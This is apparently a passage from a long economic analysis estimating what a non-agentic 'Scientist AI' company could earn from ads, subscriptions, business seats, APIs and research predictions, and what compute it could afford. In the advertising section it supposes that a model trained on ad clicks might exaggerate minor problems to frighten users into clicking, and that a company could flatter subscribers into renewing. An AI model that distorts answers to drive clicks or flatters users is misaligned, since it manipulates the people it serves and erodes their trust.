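### Subscriptions, business seats and answers sold to software

ChatGPT's roughly 100 million subscribers bring in about $190 each a year, not counting advertising. Some are paying for agent features, such as the coding tool Codex, so a company without agents would lose part of that money.

Tripling its subscribers would bring OpenAI close to the 325 million paid subscriptions that Alphabet has across services such as YouTube Premium and Google One, according to Verdict. Alphabet's figure shows that hundreds of millions of people will pay a technology company every month, but they get storage and ad-free video in return, and one person can hold several subscriptions. OpenAI also can't count on steady growth. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, because consumers and businesses both increased their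 spending by less than it had expected (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026)).

Google sold 8 million paid business seats of Gemini Enterprise in four months, according to Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary of Alphabet's earnings call. At that pace, Google would sell 24 million seats a year and have about 120 million after five years. Google also markets the product for building agents, so some of these customers might not have paid for a product that only answered questions.

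Revenue from the API is the hardest to estimate, because the same interface serves scripts, chatbots and agents. Search Engine Roundtable reports that Google's models process nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for API customers, which is about 17 quadrillion a year. At an average price of $1 per million tokens, that would bring in about $17 billion a year. If half of the tokens go to answers, answers would account for about $8 billion of that. Both the price and the share are guesses.

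Some professionals already pay far more for reliable information than any chatbot subscriber does. RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis and the scientific publisher Elsevier, had revenue of about £9.4 billion in 2024. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, had about $7.3 billion. Bloomberg is private, but outside estimates put its revenue above $12 billion, most of it from terminals that cost roughly $30,000 a year each. Together the three take in a little over $30 billion, about a seventh of what Google earns from Search. Some of that revenue pays for things other than answers, since RELX also runs trade fairs, Thomson Reuters sells tax software, and traders use Bloomberg terminals to place orders.

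### Low, middle and high estimates

A simple illustrative estimate assumes 2 billion users worth $60 a year each in advertising, 300 million subscribers paying $240, and 200 million business seats at $360:

2 billion × $60 + 300 million × $240 + 200 million × $360 = $264 billion a year.

That is only slightly more than Search earns now. It is also close to the $280 billion or more that OpenAI projects for 2030 from all its products, including agents, according to Fortune (2026). But $60 per user is 20 times what ChatGPT's ads earn, and selling 200 million seats would take more than eight years at Google's pace.

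The next table uses reported figures where they exist. In the low case, the company stays at about today's scale. The middle and high cases are for around 2030. All three describe a company with ChatGPT's popularity among consumers and Google's sales to businesses, so a new entrant would probably earn less.

| Source of revenue | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 1 billion users × $3 = $3 billion | 2 billion × $12.50 = $25 billion | 2.75 billion × $36 = $100 billion |
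| Consumer subscriptions | 100 million × $190 = $19 billion | 170 million × $190 = $32 billion | 325 million × $240 = $78 billion |
| Business seats | 8 million × $360 = $3 billion | 60 million × $360 = $22 billion | 120 million × $360 = $43 billion |
| Answers sold through an API | $4 billion | $8 billion | $17 billion |
| Total | $29 billion | $87 billion | $238 billion |

In the middle case, the company earns in 2030 the ad revenue that OpenAI forecasts for 2028. 8.5% of its users subscribe, the same share as ChatGPT's today, and it sells seats at half of Google's early pace. In the high case, the company earns the ad revenue that OpenAI forecasts for 2030, has as many paid subscriptions as Alphabet, and keeps selling seats at Google's pace. The API price halves in both the low and high cases, but the company gains no API customers in the low case, while API volume quadruples in the high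 case. The seat price of $360 is illustrative in all three cases.

Advertising accounts for nearly half of the difference between the low and high totals, so the estimate depends heavily on whether OpenAI's ad forecast is right. Even the high total is well below the $352 billion that OpenAI's valuation requires under the earlier illustrative assumptions.

### Competition from free answers and from agents

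All these estimates assume that prices don't fall, but answers are getting cheaper to produce. Google cut the cost of serving its Gemini models by 78% per unit in 2025, according to Statementdog, and competitors can make similar savings. An employer that finds seats too expensive could also host an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If competition forced prices down by the same 78% and nobody bought more, the middle case's revenue from subscriptions, seats and the API would fall from $62 billion to about $14 billion, and its total revenue would fall to $39 billion.

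Advertising offers some protection from price competition, because rivals can't undercut a free service. A rival could show fewer ads, but advertisers would still want to reach the users of the most popular service. Google has kept its high margins for years despite free competitors. But federal judges have ruled that Google illegally monopolized both search and advertising technology, according to Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers*, and a company with several strong rivals might not be able to charge advertisers as much.

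Subscriptions have also held up, with tens of millions of people paying for ChatGPT even though OpenAI and Google both offer free chatbots. Some want the best model or higher usage limits, and others probably like a product they know. These customers would have less reason to keep paying if the free models became good enough for everything they ask.

Companies that sell agents could also hurt an answers business by giving answers away. Anthropic is already close to doing this. It promised in a Super Bowl commercial to keep Claude free of ads, Axios reports, and its sales to businesses help it afford that promise. An employer that buys agents from Anthropic also gets a chatbot and has little reason to pay another vendor for one. At worst, the answers company would lose all its subscriptions and seats, leaving it with $33 billion in the middle case and $117 billion in the high case, mostly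 from advertising.

The worst case is unlikely as long as some customers don't want agents. A hospital might refuse to give patient records to a system that can also send messages or change prescriptions. The hospital could buy an agent and switch off its tools, but a product that never had them would be easier to approve. It is unknown how many employers would pay extra for this, and the premium would shrink if agents built up a good safety record.

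### Whether agents would take the advertising money

The plumber in the earlier example pays for clicks because the person who clicks may hire him. If people let agents do their shopping, nobody looks at the ad. An agent that compares ten plumbers on price and reviews doesn't need a sponsored link, and the plumber would rather offer a discount or pay the agent's maker a commission. The company that controls the agent might then collect the money that now goes to search ads.

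So far, people seem to prefer making purchases themselves. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let users buy products without leaving ChatGPT, and it shelved the feature six months later. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026) quotes an analysis concluding that ChatGPT may be better at influencing purchases than completing them. Shoppers who reach a retailer's site from an AI service are more likely to buy than other visitors and place larger orders, which is good news for a company that only gives advice. But The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks* mentions transaction problems as well as slow adoption, and a later version without those problems could do better. Routine purchases such as printer ink also look easier to hand over to an agent than purchases such as a sofa or a holiday.

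There is little public evidence on how well ChatGPT's ads work. OpenAI's announcement in August gives one example, presumably one of its better results. An online retailer's sales over 28 days were three times what it spent on ads. Unless the new customers buy again, the retailer makes money only if it keeps more than a third of the price after paying for the goods.

### Whether advertisers would distort the answers

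OpenAI promises that ads are labeled, appear separately and do not influence what ChatGPT says. Samantha Jacobson, who runs its partnerships with advertisers, said OpenAI would protect users' trust even at the expense of revenue. Digiday doubts that such pledges last. Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission over its privacy promises in 2011, but the company Cambridge Analytica later obtained data on up to 87 million people. OpenAI has more to lose than a search company because people confide in ChatGPT about their marriages and debts.

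Advertising could undermine a Scientist AI's design as well as the company's reputation. Training the model to earn more ad clicks would violate consequence invariance, because it would reward answers for their effect on users. The model might learn to describe a minor leak as an emergency because worried people click on ads for plumbers. It would then have something like a goal, even though it still only wrote text.

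The company could avoid this by having one model answer the question and separate software choose an ad from the question's text, without sending anything back to the model's training. Outside auditors could check the separation. The ad software would still learn to influence people, as it does at Google and Meta. Most ad campaigns in ChatGPT are already billed by the click or use bidding designed to produce outcomes such as sales. So the separation protects the answers but may not protect the user. The company also gives up whatever extra revenue slanted answers would bring. Selling seats and subscriptions doesn't create this temptation, although a company could still be tempted to flatter subscribers into renewing.

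### Who would pay for probabilities

A Scientist AI might give a 45% chance that a drug damages the liver, while a competitor's chatbot confidently says it doesn't. Many people would probably prefer the confident answer, at least until it turned out to be wrong. If, as a guess, a fifth of the users and subscribers in the middle case left for this reason, the company would lose about $11 billion a year.

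Better presentation would solve part of the problem. The product could answer "probably not" and show the number only to users who ask for it. For most everyday questions, the probability would be close to 100% anyway. Weather forecasts have also shown people chances of rain for decades.

In medicine, law and finance, accurate probabilities can be worth much more than a pleasant conversation. A system is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives an 80% probability, about 80% turn out to be true. Imagine a bank that earns $100 on a $1,000 loan if the borrower repays and loses the whole $1,000 if not. Lending is profitable only if the chance of default is below about 9%. Suppose an overconfident model puts the chance at 5% for a group of applicants whose real chance is 15%. The bank approves them and can expect to lose

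0.15 × $1,000 − 0.85 × $100 = $65 per loan.

For every 100,000 such loans, the bank loses $6.5 million, so a calibrated model would be worth up to that amount to it. Banks already use statistical models for ordinary lending, and the gain would be smaller wherever those are well calibrated. A new vendor has a larger opportunity in questions without well-organized data on past cases, such as whether a court will uphold an unusual contract.

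These buyers may also need to trace an answer back to evidence they can check. A court can sanction a lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist, and a doctor has to justify a diagnosis. Scientist AI's separation of claims from facts should suit these buyers well, if it works at the scale of frontier models.

If five million professionals each paid $5,000 a year, the revenue would add $25 billion to the totals in the table. Both numbers are invented, but the price is a sixth of what a Bloomberg terminal costs. That revenue would be ambitious for one company, because it nearly matches what RELX, Thomson Reuters and Bloomberg earn together. Those firms also own much of the material that professionals rely on, such as Westlaw's notes on court decisions and Bloomberg's market data. An AI company would have to license this material and share the revenue, or persuade customers that its answers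 are reliable without it.

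## What a company selling scientific predictions could earn

Research is another market where buyers have good reason to pay for accurate probabilities. A company could sell drug makers, chemical firms and universities a system that proposes hypotheses and estimates the probabilities of experimental outcomes. Scientists would choose and run the experiments. Bengio and colleagues foresee this as one use of Scientist AI.

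The company could charge a fee for its predictions, take a royalty (a percentage of sales) on whatever customers discover with them, or own the discoveries. Fees bring in money soonest. Owning a successful drug brings in the most, but the owner also pays for the drugs that fail.

### Fees from research budgets

A drug maker would buy predictions mainly to avoid expensive failures. Suppose it has ten candidate drugs, only one of which works, and testing each in patients costs $100 million. A system that correctly rules out five of the failures beforehand saves $500 million. But if the system also has a 10% chance of ruling out the good drug, which would be worth $3 billion, the expected loss is about $300 million. The predictions are then worth about $200 million, and the seller can charge only part of that.

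Research budgets set a rough ceiling on fees. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), an essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett for the research institute Epoch AI, puts private research spending in the United States at about $1 trillion a year and public money at about a quarter of the total. That implies total US spending of about $1.3 trillion. If the US accounts for 40% of the world's research spending, which is a guess, the world spends about $3.3 trillion a year.

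Drug research accounts for perhaps $300 billion of that, another illustrative figure. A seller that received 10% of it would earn $30 billion a year. That is a high price for predictions alone, because drug makers would still have to pay for laboratories, staff and trials. They could afford it only if the predictions let them skip enough experiments or find enough additional drugs.

Actual contracts are far smaller. Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet subsidiary that designs drugs with AI, received $45 million upfront from Eli Lilly in 2024, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. A seller would need about 670 payments of that size a year to earn $30 billion. Isomorphic can earn up to another $1.7 billion from Lilly if the work succeeds. The upfront payment is less than 3% of the maximum, so Lilly has agreed to pay mainly for results.

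### Royalties and ownership

Now suppose the company's predictions lead to 20 new drugs a year. Each sells for $1 billion a year for ten years, and the company gets a 10% royalty. Every year's group of new drugs adds $2 billion to its annual revenue. After ten years of launches, 200 drugs are on sale and royalties level off at

200 × $1 billion × 10% = $20 billion a year.

If testing and approval take ten years, the company receives its first royalties in year 11 and reaches $20 billion only in year 20. To an investor who wants a return of 12% a year, $20 billion in year 20 is worth about $2.1 billion today. Drug royalties also arrive too late to help cover compute payments due in the next five years.

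Twenty drugs a year is an optimistic assumption. Regulators have never approved an AI-designed drug, according to NDTV's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion In Sequoia-Led Funding Round*, though one from Insilico Medicine is in a late-stage trial in China. Isomorphic's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told the interviewer that he wants to build a platform for "hundreds of drugs a year".

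New materials could earn money sooner than new drugs because they don't need clinical trials. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) cites an estimate from Cypris R&D Intelligence that AI could in some cases cut the time to develop a material from 10–20 years to one or two. A manufacturer still has to test whether it can make the material cheaply and reliably, and many materials will sell for much less than a successful drug.

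If the company owned the 20 drugs a year, sales would eventually reach $200 billion, ten times the royalties, but it would have to pay for the trials. If each approved drug costs $2 billion to develop, including failures, and the company spends this evenly over ten years, it would spend $220 billion before selling anything and $40 billion a year after that. The initial $220 billion is close to the $248 billion that investors have put into Anthropic. The AI could still only make predictions, with people running the trials, but the company would have become a very large drug maker.

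Customers may also refuse to share their discoveries. In December 2026 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $100 million on Lila Sciences' AI and robotic laboratories to look for new materials (CNA, *Amazon taps AI startup Lila Sciences to find new materials*). Amazon will own whatever the program discovers, and Lila gets a share of revenue only when its own scientists drive a discovery. Customers who bring their own research problems to a Scientist AI would probably want similar terms, and the seller would then earn only fees.

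### How little innovators keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, William Nordhaus (2005) estimated that US innovators kept only about 2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and concluded that most of the benefit went to consumers. He explains the 1990s bubble in technology shares with the "alchemist fallacy", in which an alchemist who learns to make gold expects to get rich at today's gold price, forgetting that gold will be cheap once it is easy to make.

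Suppose a prediction leads to a drug worth $100 billion to patients and others who benefit. At Nordhaus's average of 2%, the innovators make $2 billion in profit. If the drug maker passes on a tenth of that to the company that made the prediction, that company gets $200 million, or 0.2% of the benefit.

The share is probably higher for drugs, since a patent lets the drug maker keep copies off the market for years. Predictions are harder to protect. A customer can't easily judge a new hypothesis without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to buy it. The seller can avoid this problem by charging for access in advance and publishing how often its past predictions came true. But many of the most useful discoveries, such as the cause of a disease, help every drug maker, including those that paid nothing.

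Nordhaus's estimate also counts against companies that sell agents. At its offer price, Anthropic would need a profit of about $106 billion a year under the earlier illustrative assumptions. If that were 2% of the social value of its products, they would have to provide $5.3 trillion in benefits a year, more than the $3.75 trillion average in the IDC estimate that Anthropic cites for all AI. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Nordhaus counts only profits from innovation, and part of the $106 billion would be an ordinary return on the money invested. Still, his estimate gives investors a reason to doubt that any AI company can keep a large share of the value it creates, whether it sells predictions or labor.

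### The case for automating routine work instead

Erdil and Barnett argue that research will never provide most of AI's economic value. They grant that a technology that automated all research and did nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly economic growth. But they think the same technology would be worth more doing other jobs.

Erdil and Barnett begin with the sources of past growth. US output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Roughly half of that came from giving workers more capital, such as machines and buildings. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the part of growth that additional labor and capital can't explain. Private research contributed about 0.2 points, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and Erdil and Barnett infer a similar contribution from public research. Together, private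 and public research explain about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth in output per hour. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge account for much of the remaining growth in total factor productivity.

The US spends about five times as much on capital investment as on private research, and about 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor. Erdil and Barnett estimate that 1% more labor raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of 1% more research. Even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, which they doubt, 1% more research would raise output only about half as much as 1% more labor.

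Erdil and Barnett also think AI will find it hard to automate researchers. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judge that only six, including writing papers and grant applications, can be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others involve work such as handling tissue samples or directing studies. By the time AI can do all 14, it will also be able to do most ordinary jobs, and employers spend far more on those. They advise AI companies that agents for office work will probably be more profitable than "Nobel Laureate"-level models that help scientists with their reasoning.

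If they are right, a company selling only predictions gives up the larger market. But their task count is a poor measure of what predictions are worth, because it covers only whether AI could do a task by itself, and a useful prediction can also make a task less necessary. A model can't prepare a tissue sample, for instance, but it might reduce the number of samples a laboratory needs from 100 to 20. The figures on past growth have a similar limit. They come from research done by people at roughly its present cost, so they are weaker evidence of what would happen if good hypotheses suddenly became very cheap.

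### Why faster science might be worth more

The best-known case for AI in science comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. According to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, the results he imagines include treatments for nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and the elimination of most cancers. Shimabukuro (2026) notes that Amodei allows for delays from animal experiments, hardware design and clinical trials, which reasoning alone can't eliminate. His forecast is for "powerful AI", and a system that leaves every experiment to people might achieve less.

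If he is right, most of the benefit would not appear in productivity statistics. If a treatment gave a million retired people one more healthy year each, and each valued that year at $100,000, it would be worth $100 billion to them but add almost nothing to output per hour of work. Faster science could therefore be worth more to humanity than automated office work, even if Erdil and Barnett are right about the growth figures.

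That wouldn't necessarily make it worth more to an AI company. Patients and health insurers pay for treatments, and competition or government price controls may keep the price well below what an extra year of life is worth. So Amodei may be right about the benefits even if Erdil and Barnett are right about who can earn money from them.

Others expect research to matter most because AI could be used to improve AI. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply to the Epoch essay, contrasts its argument with the common expectation of an "intelligence explosion followed by an industrial explosion". On that view, AI systems first automate AI research, and the much better resulting systems then automate the rest of the economy. A small research market could then lead to all the other markets.

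Erdil and Barnett think this is unlikely because AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as ideas. If more ideas can't easily make up for a shortage of computing power, progress slows until someone builds more chips and data centers. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of how far one can replace the other. In a comment on *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of them accepts that AI will eventually match or surpass people at virtually everything but doesn't think this makes research the main source of value.

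A company selling only predictions would struggle to profit from an intelligence explosion. If AI developers used its predictions to build better agents, the developers would earn most of the money. If the company kept the predictions to itself, it could build a better predictor, but its sales would still be limited by its customers' research budgets.

### What investors pay for AI in science

Isomorphic is the most valuable business of this kind for which there are recent figures. In November 2026 it raised $5 billion, which BioSpace's *Isomorphic Labs breaks biotech VC fundraising record with $5B series C* calls the largest private fundraising in the industry's history. It has now raised at least $7.7 billion. Isomorphic doesn't disclose its valuation, but according to NDTV, Bloomberg had reported that it would be roughly $50 billion.

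Isomorphic Labs' main product is a set of models that predict how molecules will behave, and its own team uses them to design drugs. But Isomorphic Labs (2026) also credits "proprietary agents" that reason over biological systems, so the company does use some agents. It works on drugs for Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson, and owns other drug candidates outright. None of these drugs has produced results in patients yet. In January Hassabis expected the first clinical trials to start by the end of the year, and in November he declined to update that date.

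Fees on the scale of the Lilly contract can't justify a $50 billion valuation. If Isomorphic's shareholders want 12% a year and must wait 15 years for profits, the company would have to be worth about $274 billion by then. With the same margin and price-earnings ratio as the earlier illustration, it would need revenue of about $44 billion a year. That means owning about 44 drugs that each sell for $1 billion a year, or earning 10% royalties on about 440 of them. Investors are presumably betting on the drugs Isomorphic will own.

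Lila and Periodic Labs, by contrast, use AI to direct robots that run experiments. In Lila's laboratories, the AI uses the result of each experiment to choose the next one. Periodic's system reads the scientific literature, forms a hypothesis and directs robots that mix and test materials, according to Financial Express's *IITian rejects Meta's million-dollar job offer to launch an Nvidia-backed startup*. Both systems are autonomous agents under the usual definition, though they act only inside a laboratory.

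Lila had raised $550 million by October 2025, according to The Pharma Letter's *Lila Sciences* (2025). The last $115 million took its valuation above $1.3 billion, and CNA reports that it is in talks to raise more at a much higher valuation. Periodic raised $300 million in September 2025, according to its law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025). By May 2026 it was in advanced talks to raise at least $500 million at a $7.5 billion valuation, according to gentic.news' *Periodic Labs hits $7.5B valuation*, which relays a Forbes report.

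CuspAI may be a closer match for a company selling only predictions. The British startup builds software that helps researchers find new materials. It raised $450 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2.6 billion, five times its valuation the previous September, according to Business Standard's *Bezos backs this AI startup to discover new materials for chipmaking*. Much of the money will support laboratories it runs with partners.

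| Company | What its AI does | Latest known valuation | Reported contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs | Predicts how molecules behave, with some use of agents | About $50 billion, unconfirmed | $45 million upfront from Lilly, up to $1.7 billion later |
| Periodic Labs | Directs an autonomous laboratory | $7.5 billion, in talks | – |
| CuspAI | Predicts promising materials for researchers to test | $2.6 billion | – |
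| Lila Sciences | Directs an autonomous laboratory | Above $1.3 billion, with talks at a higher figure | Up to $100 million from Amazon |

Four companies are too few to show whether investors prefer autonomous laboratories, especially as Isomorphic also owns drug candidates and has Alphabet's backing. But all four spend money on experiments or on turning predictions into products. Michelle Lee, the chief executive of Medra, which runs a robotic laboratory, argues that the bottleneck in science is moving from making predictions to validating them. She has a commercial interest in this view, but if she is right, several AI companies could offer similar predictions at low prices while laboratories with spare capacity charge more.

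A company that sells predictions could use robots without letting an agent control them. Radical AI, another materials company, can make and analyze more than 25 alloys in a day. If its laboratory stood idle for an hour each morning while a scientist approved the day's list, it would lose about 4% of its time. Approval takes longer when every experiment depends on the previous result. At ten minutes each, 25 separate approvals would take more than four hours, and someone would have to work nights. For slower work such as animal studies or clinical trials, the time a person takes to approve the next step hardly matters.

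### Low, middle and high estimates

The next table shows estimated revenue for one leading seller of predictions. The estimates assume that research budgets stay at $300 billion for drugs and $3 trillion for everything else, and that drugs take ten years to reach the market. All the budget shares are illustrative.

| Source of revenue | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from drug research | 1% = $3 billion | 3% = $9 billion | 10% = $30 billion |
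| Fees from other research | 0.1% = $3 billion | 0.5% = $15 billion | 2% = $60 billion |
| Total around 2030 | $6 billion | $24 billion | $90 billion |
| Royalties on drugs after 20 years | 2 new drugs a year at 5% = $1 billion | 10 a year at 10% = $10 billion | 20 a year at 10% = $20 billion |
| Total after 20 years | $7 billion | $34 billion | $110 billion |

Even the low case requires much more business than the known contracts provide. Earning $3 billion from drug research would take 67 upfront payments the size of Lilly's every year. Earning $3 billion from other research would take 30 deals the size of Amazon's, if Amazon spent the full $100 million in one year. Reaching the middle case by 2030 would require very fast growth. The high case would provide only about a fifth of the $423 billion that Anthropic's offer price requires.

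The totals after 20 years may also count some money twice, because a drug maker that pays a royalty will probably insist on a lower fee. But research budgets may grow. If good predictions doubled the number of useful drugs per research dollar, drug makers would have reason to start projects they now reject as too risky. If all research budgets doubled and the seller kept the same share of them, fees in the middle case would rise from $24 billion to $48 billion a year.

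## What a non-agentic company would be worth and what compute it could pay for

The formula that turns a share price into required revenue also works in reverse. If a company will have revenue R in T years, buyers who want a yearly return r can pay

V = m × k × R / (1 + r)^T

for it today. With the same illustrative inputs as before (a 12% return over five years, a net margin m of 25% and a price-earnings ratio k of 25), each dollar of revenue in the fifth year is worth about $3.55 now.

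A company that sold both answers and scientific predictions would earn $294 billion a year, with $264 billion from answers, according to the simple estimate, and $30 billion from research fees. It would be worth about $1.04 trillion today, or about $0.35 trillion if it earned only a third of that amount. The estimates that use reported figures where they exist already describe a single leading company, and two of the three are much lower.

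| Case | Answers | Research fees | Total revenue per year | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple illustration | $264 billion | $30 billion | $294 billion | $1.04 trillion |
| Low | $29 billion | $6 billion | $35 billion | $0.12 trillion |
| Middle | $87 billion | $24 billion | $111 billion | $0.39 trillion |
| High | $238 billion | $90 billion | $328 billion | $1.16 trillion |

In the middle case, the company is worth about a quarter of Anthropic's value at its offer price. The high case comes close to OpenAI's $1.25 trillion, but only if the company meets OpenAI's ad forecast for 2030, matches Alphabet's paid subscriptions and collects a tenth of the world's spending on drug research.

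The next table changes one input at a time from the middle case. The revenue figures come from the low and high cases.

| Input changed | Value with the worse input | Value with the better input |
|---|---|---|
| Margin × price-earnings ratio (3.75 or Alphabet's 11.3, instead of 6.25) | $236 billion | $712 billion |
| Advertising ($3 billion or $100 billion) | $316 billion | $660 billion |
| Research fees ($6 billion or $90 billion) | $330 billion | $628 billion |
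| Consumer subscriptions ($19 billion or $78 billion) | $348 billion | $557 billion |
| Business seats ($3 billion or $43 billion) | $326 billion | $468 billion |
| Investors' return (20% or 8%) | $279 billion | $472 billion |
| API sales ($4 billion or $17 billion) | $379 billion | $426 billion |

Of the individual inputs, the one that matters most is how much investors will pay per dollar of revenue. Total revenue matters even more, because its sources could all turn out badly or well together, and the company's value would then range from $124 billion to $1.16 trillion. If the company had the high case's revenue and investors paid as much per dollar of it as they do for Alphabet's, it would be worth $2.1 trillion, more than Anthropic at its offer price, but getting both would take a lot of luck.

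The illustrative inputs may be generous. PitchBook (2026) calculated in June that Anthropic's valuation at the time, $965 billion, required 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion. That is $2.14 to $2.80 of value per dollar of that revenue. At those rates, the middle case is worth $238 billion to $310 billion. PitchBook also found that Anthropic's fair value would fall by at least 70% if its gross margin dropped below 35%. A company selling answers would face the same problem if its computing costs were too high.

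### Tokens used by answers and by agents

AI companies need compute to train models and to run them for users, which is called inference. Answering a question takes far less inference than running an agent. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents built on eight models fix 500 real software problems, four times each. On average, a task took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a coding question that a model answered in one go, and about 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code.

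Most of these were input tokens, because the agent sends the model the whole history of its work again at every step. Imagine an agent that takes 50 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens to the history. The history ends up only 100,000 tokens long, but over the whole task the model reads

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens.

Agents can store the results of earlier reading and reuse them more cheaply, so the difference in cost is smaller than the difference in tokens. Bai and colleagues found that agents were still much more expensive even with this storage. They also found that the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and that using more tokens did not reliably improve the results. In the expensive runs, agents often viewed or edited the same files again.

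The study compares different sets of tasks, so it doesn't measure how much more an agent costs than a plain answer to the same question. Hard questions can also be expensive. In *GABench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents analyze networks of linked data, open-ended questions took an average of about 186,000 input tokens, and agents answered at most about 12% of them correctly. A company that didn't let its model look things up step by step would save these tokens, but it might lose customers who ask hard questions.

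Using fewer tokens doesn't necessarily make a company more profitable, because customers who use agents pay for the tokens. *AIM* (2026) describes an automated research system that read about 90 million tokens per run on one programming task and scored 90.5%. A simpler system read about half a million and scored 76.3%. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, the better result costs $90 instead of 50 cents. Many employers would pay the difference, and the seller would take in 180 times as much.

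### How much a non-agentic company could save

Inference is the smaller part of a frontier developer's compute bill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers. It estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, and that training, research and the company's own use of Claude cost at least $5.93 billion. Training, research and internal use cost about 36% of revenue, while serving customers cost about 15%, which is the most a company could save by serving them more cheaply.

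A non-agentic company could also skip the training that makes models good at long tasks. That training may be expensive because it involves running agents over and over, but Anthropic doesn't publish its cost. The non-agentic company would still have to train a model good enough to compete with ChatGPT, and then replace it regularly. It would also lose some productivity if it stopped its own researchers and programmers from using agents.

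OpenAI's accounts for 2025 suggest that selling mostly answers is expensive. It reportedly had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. The journalist Ed Zitron published these figures, and Cape Fear Advisors treats them as reported rather than filed. ChatGPT probably provided most of the revenue, but the costs also include training models for agents.

To earn the 25% net margin at a tax rate of 17%, a non-agentic company has to keep its total costs to about 70% of revenue. If staff, marketing and everything else take 25% of revenue, which is a guess, 45% is left for compute. That would be about $16 billion a year in the low case, $50 billion in the middle case and $148 billion in the high case.

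Even the low figure is close to what Anthropic was spending in early 2026, about $18 billion a year, so a non-agentic company could probably pay for a model as good as that year's. Keeping up with Anthropic later would be much harder. Anthropic's contracts average about $140 billion a year over the next five years. If it keeps using about two thirds of its compute for training, research and internal work, it will spend about $92 billion a year on them. In the middle case, a non-agentic company that spends 15% of its revenue on serving customers has $33 billion left for training and research. It would need revenue of about $308 billion to match Anthropic.

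A non-agentic company might not have to match the best models. People who ask for recipes or help with a letter may not notice that a model is a year behind the best one, though lawyers and scientists are more likely to.

### The cost of calculating probabilities

Scientist AI could need much more compute per answer than a chatbot does, because it has to weigh many possible theories. If 2 billion people each asked 20 questions a week, and an ordinary answer took 1,000 tokens at $1 per million tokens, answering them would cost about $2.1 billion a year. If the model had to work through 100 theories for each answer, and each theory cost as much as an ordinary answer, the total would be about $208 billion a year, nearly twice the company's revenue in the middle case.

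The company could reduce this cost by training a network to estimate the average over theories directly, which would move much of it from inference to training. It could also do the full calculation only for customers who need it. An answer that took a million times as much computation as an ordinary one would cost $1,000 at the same rate. That is far too much for a free chatbot but very little for a drug maker deciding whether to start a $100 million trial.

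Nobody has measured either cost at the scale of a frontier model. If good probabilities need heavy computation for every question, Scientist AI might be affordable only for research and professional work, and the estimate would have to exclude most of the revenue from advertising and consumer subscriptions.

### Starting a new company

A new company can sign compute contracts and sell shares on terms that suit its plan. Investors only have to believe that the chance of success justifies the share price. If they see a 10% chance of the middle case and expect the company to be worth nothing otherwise, they would value it at about $39 billion.

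Whether that is enough depends on how much the company must spend before it has customers. Training and research at Anthropic's early 2026 pace would cost about $12 billion a year, or $36 billion over three years. If the company were worth $39 billion, investors who supplied the whole sum would want about 92% of it, leaving about 8% for the founders and staff. If the investors saw a 25% chance of success, the company would be worth about $98 billion, and they would want only 37%.

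Investors could start with a few billion dollars and pay more if the early results were good. A new company could try to sell predictions to a few drug makers before competing with ChatGPT. It would be free of contracts made for another plan, but it would lack ChatGPT's users.

### Converting an existing company

An existing developer has customers, staff and models, but its share price and contracts are based on a different business. If Anthropic gave up agents and somehow achieved the middle case, the business would be worth $394 billion. Anthropic would also have about $239 billion in cash, including the money it raised in and around the listing. The total would be $633 billion, 58% less than the valuation implied by the offer price.

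Anthropic would then have too much compute. Even if it could afford $50 billion of compute a year, $450 billion of the $700 billion due over the next five years would pay for capacity it couldn't use profitably. The table shows how the effect on shareholders varies with the share of that money Anthropic could recover by reselling the capacity. It ignores taxes, the timing of payments and any contracts Anthropic could cancel.

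| Outcome for Anthropic | Value of the company | Value per share |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, current plan | $1,500 billion | $83 |
| Switch, with no loss on surplus compute | $633 billion | $35 |
| Switch, resells the surplus at 70% of cost | $498 billion | $28 |
| Switch, resells the surplus at 50% of cost | $408 billion | $23 |
| Switch, can't resell any of it | $183 billion | $10 |

Anthropic could probably resell much of the capacity while its rivals are short of it. But if several developers gave up agents at once, or if demand for AI fell, many companies would try to sell capacity at the same time.

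The table probably overstates what Anthropic would be worth as a non-agentic company. The middle case assumes 2 billion users and $25 billion in advertising revenue, but Anthropic's business depends on large employers, and it has promised not to put ads in Claude. Without ads, the business would be worth $305 billion instead of $394 billion.

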